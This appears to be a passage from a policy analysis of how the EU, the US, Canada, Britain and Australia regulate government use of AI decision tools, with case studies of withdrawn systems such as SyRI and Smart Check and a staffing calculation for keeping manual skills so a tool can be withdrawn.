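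These rules would work better for some of the changes at the invented sickness benefits office than for others. When the fraud team starts investigating people with high scores, it gives the tool a new purpose, and the office would have to assess it again. It is less clear whether the office could run first-time claims through the tool, because that depends on the instructions. Doing so breaks them if they limit the tool to renewals by people who have claimed for at least two years, but not if they just say "sickness benefit claims". A supplier that wants to sell to many offices has a reason to choose the broader wording, although it then needs evidence that the tool works for everyone covered.

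A manager who cuts the time for human review might not break the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", but it doesn't mention time, and it leaves agencies free to organise their own resources. A court might still decide that support includes enough time for each case.

Officials who start treating advice as a decision would be the hardest to catch. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people, and a supplier might put a summarising tool in that category. If officials later stop reading the files, the summaries matter much more, but the tool's stated purpose hasn't changed. The problem may be worse for language models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems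 can be harder to identify.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, and the accompanying explanation excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. An agency could therefore face stricter rules for an accurate risk score than for a formula it knows is wrong.

The Act requires agencies to monitor the systems it does cover and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when they follow the instructions. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. They must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use and update that assessment when circumstances change, according to a 2024 guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

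A regulator can temporarily exempt a system from the advance assessment for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment or key industrial assets. A backlog is not one of these grounds, though a government might argue that long waits endanger health. Even then, the regulator would still have to conclude that the system met the Act's technical requirements, and other member states would have 15 days to object.

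None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for public services, asylum and courts. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a tool in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it must comply, and in that time it might extend the tool to new groups of people without changing the design.

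The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The delay also didn't satisfy Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly bought time.

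### Waivers in the United States

*Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), issued by the White House budget office and usually called M-25-21, already sets rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a tool before using it and assess its impact before and throughout its use, according to the National Law Review. They need a plan to stop using it when it performs badly, and must give it up if they can't reduce the risks properly. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days to document compliance, a period that ended in April 2026.

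Each agency has a chief AI officer, who sets up an independent review of high-impact uses before the agency accepts their risks. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the same officer can waive the requirements, but the agency must publish each waiver and report it to the budget office. One ground for a waiver is that a requirement would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. An agency with hundreds of thousands of people waiting for benefits could plausibly argue that more testing would create such an impediment, and the officer who judges that argument is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

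The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, has gone further. Its chief AI officer can waive any requirement of a directive that took effect in September, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects that these waivers have no expiry date and require no independent review or notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's duty to publish waivers should still apply to high-impact tools. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a competent official could easily explain away any conflict with the law or that policy.

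An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a tool isn't high-impact. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Almost any decision-support tool can be described as supporting an evaluation, so benefits and immigration offices could use similar reasoning to exempt many of their tools.

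M-25-21 may also encourage use beyond validation, because it directs agencies to share their models and reuse "assessments of AI performance". Reuse avoids repeating work when two offices have similar cases, but when the cases differ, the second office may use a model on cases the assessment didn't cover. Bowman raises this problem about Homeland Security, where one part of the department may adopt a model that another part built and reviewed for a different mission.

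Agencies may also lack the staff to comply. M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is one official's opinion and doesn't show that the department has dropped any particular check. But the remark fits both the workload view and the political one, because the cuts created the shortage.

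Later investigators may struggle to find out how an agency used an AI tool. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. An AI draft or summary can become one if the agency relies on it in a decision, but agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as the next version exists. If an agency deletes the AI's draft once an official signs the final decision, nobody can measure how much the official changed. The EU Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months.

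### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's 2019 directive covers automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. Before using one, a department must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must update its answers when the system's function or scope changes. This requirement works better than the EU's approach when a tool is used on new groups of people, because it doesn't depend on how broadly a supplier described the tool.

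In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using statistical models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In 2022 it extended the approach to other countries and published an impact assessment for the larger system. It cited the growing number of applications as a reason for using the models. On the assessment questionnaire, departments give their reasons for automating, and one possible answer is an "existing backlog of work or cases". A researcher could use those answers to see whether tools adopted because of a backlog later spread further than others.

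The directive's main weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, although it requires outside experts to review riskier systems. The government can also change the directive without asking Parliament, because it is an instruction from the government to its own departments.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the rules on automated decisions, in force since February 2026, depend instead on whether a decision with significant effects had "meaningful human involvement". If it didn't, the agency must tell the person affected and let them challenge the decision and have a human review it. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive information, such as someone's religion or political opinions, which asylum claims often contain.

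The British test concerns what the reviewer does, not whether the tool works. It could identify an official who signs decisions without reading them, which an assessment of the software would miss. But it doesn't require the tool to be retested when an agency changes the model, drops the expert checks or applies the tool to other people. An official may also be meaningfully involved and still be misled by a faulty summary. And ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, so a government under pressure to clear a backlog could lower the standard for everyone instead of seeking an exemption.

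Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes requiring British agencies to get authorisation for each specified use of a tool and to apply again before repurposing it. High-risk tools would also have sunset clauses, under which permission expires on a fixed date unless the agency shows why use should continue. But if the agency could no longer manage without the tool, the reviewing authority would have to choose between renewing the permission and letting cases pile up.

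Australia has moved slowly since Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted the recommendations, some of them only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower privacy rule will require organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make or help make. The rule covers hand-written formulas as well as AI, so it would have covered Robodebt. But it would not have required the department to tell recipients how it calculated their debts, or to test the calculation.

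### Whether outsiders can see if agencies comply

Public registers are supposed to let people outside government check which algorithms it uses. Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 departments and agencies. They found that the entries describe what the technology can do but mostly leave out the judgement and training staff need to use it, and how staff handle uncertain results.

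The register has fields for data sources, developers, status and results, among others. None of the fields that Das and colleagues list records which people or working conditions the tests covered, so a reader couldn't use them to tell whether a department had gone beyond a validated use. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, but these can still do harm. An asylum summary that only officials see would presumably count as internal.

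Das and colleagues studied the register entries, not the systems, so their findings don't show that departments have broken the directive. The register would be more useful if it recorded the use each system was tested for and kept old versions of each entry. Researchers could then see when a service piloted with one group was extended to everyone.

Britain's register had a more basic problem, because departments didn't fill it in. The government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the register had only 33 entries in January 2025. It has grown since then, but its early history shows that calling a duty mandatory isn't enough to make departments comply. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts. That figure doesn't show how many entries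 were missing, because many of the contracts come from bodies outside central government, and one contract can cover several tools or none that need an entry.

Without a law that requires a new test, British challengers have to rely on general legal principles. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools for Open Rights Group. They concluded that the ministry was probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about the tools, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They also think fairness requires the ministry to show applicants the tools' summaries.

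The opinion relies partly on the *Tameside* duty, which requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries before making a decision. The barristers argue that the Home Office should have investigated the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether something other than AI could save as much time. If a court agreed, the duty could work somewhat like a requirement to retest, because a ministry that dropped the pilot's expert screening would have to find out what difference that made. That argument is stronger now that 22% of summaries have failed at first review in later checks, since the barristers had only the pilot's 9%.

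But this is a legal opinion written for a campaign group, and a judge might give the ministry more freedom to decide how much investigation is enough. Applicants also can't easily challenge a tool they don't know about, so the lack of disclosure makes the other alleged failings harder to challenge.

### How four tools ended

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2014, and officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil rights groups, later joined by a trade union, sued in 2018. Philip Alston, the UN expert who criticised the digital welfare state, supported them.

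On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the judges couldn't check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They found that this law lacked adequate safeguards, but didn't rule that governments may never combine records to find fraud. The government didn't appeal.

The case took almost two years, and by its end the SyRI law was more than five years old. Stopping SyRI was easy in practice, because investigators still had their ordinary methods and the system had not uncovered a single case of fraud, as the newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported in 2019. But the government didn't give up the idea. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that officials had continued similar profiling in some neighbourhoods, and in 2024 Parliament passed a wider law on sharing data between agencies,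 which critics call "Super SyRI".

The UK Home Office ended its visa sorting tool without a court ruling. From 2015 the tool had graded applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny and refused them more often. Those refusals could make an applicant's nationality look riskier, so the tool's record partly reflected the effects of its earlier grades. Inspectors had warned in 2017 that the grades might influence decisions too much.

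The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool with Foxglove's help. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. It introduced an interim way of sorting applications that didn't use nationality, and has since adopted another tool that sorts visa applications by complexity. Officials could keep deciding applications because they had always made the final decisions. The pandemic had also sharply reduced the number of applications, which made this an unusually easy time to change the process. The case doesn't show whether the Home Office could have stopped using the tool as quickly with a large backlog.

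Agencies have sometimes stopped using tools without being sued. In 2017 the child welfare department in Illinois dropped software meant to predict which children would suffer serious harm. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the software had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but had failed to flag some children who then died. The department's director concluded that the software wasn't predicting the worst cases. Caseworkers were still assessing families themselves, so they could continue without it. The department acted on its own experience, but only after deaths had made the failures obvious.

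Amsterdam stopped earlier, before its tool became part of ordinary work. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and tested it for fairness before trying it on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the trial showed new biases, including one against women, and the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned the model before the end of 2023 and kept its existing process. This is the clearest success for monitoring among the four, because the city compared the tool with its staff under real conditions and acted on the result.

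### What these cases show about going back

All four tools helped choose whom to examine, and in each case people still knew how to examine the files. The same is broadly true of Robodebt. These examples are evidence against the idea that delegating to software is generally irreversible. They are weaker evidence about tools that summarise files or draft decisions, because such tools do some of the work through which officials learn to decide cases.

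The British Post Office shows how difficult it can be to withdraw software that an organisation depends on every day. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in its Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, which the Post Office had blamed on the people running the branches. In 2025 the Post Office was still extending its contract with the supplier, Fujitsu, because a replacement wasn't ready. Horizon isn't AI, and the later versions are more reliable than the early ones. But branches can't operate without such a system, so the Post Office couldn't withdraw it quickly even after a court defeat and a national scandal. The delay was long, but it wasn't the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

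An agency could prepare for a tool's withdrawal by having staff decide some cases without it. Suppose an appeals office handles 1,000 cases a month, and each takes three hours without a drafting tool and 45 minutes with it, roughly the saving that Nevada officials described in 2025.

| Monthly work | Hours needed | Cases staff could decide if the tool stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with the tool | 750 | 250 |
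| 10% by hand, the rest with the tool | 975 | 325 |
| All cases by hand | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Deciding 10% of cases by hand adds 225 hours a month, but the office still saves about two-thirds of the original time. If officials take turns, each spends almost a third of their working time deciding cases from scratch, which should keep their skills fresh. The office could also compare the two sets of decisions to check how well the tool was working.

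That would preserve the staff's skill, but the office would still have too few people to work without the tool. If a court ordered it to stop using the tool, its staff could decide only 325 cases a month, and the other 675 would join the backlog. The office would need about three times as many staff to keep up. A rule that allows a regulator to withdraw a tool therefore needs a plan for the cases, such as money for temporary staff or permission to let the less urgent ones wait. Otherwise the regulator may leave a faulty tool in place because the backlog from withdrawing it looks worse.
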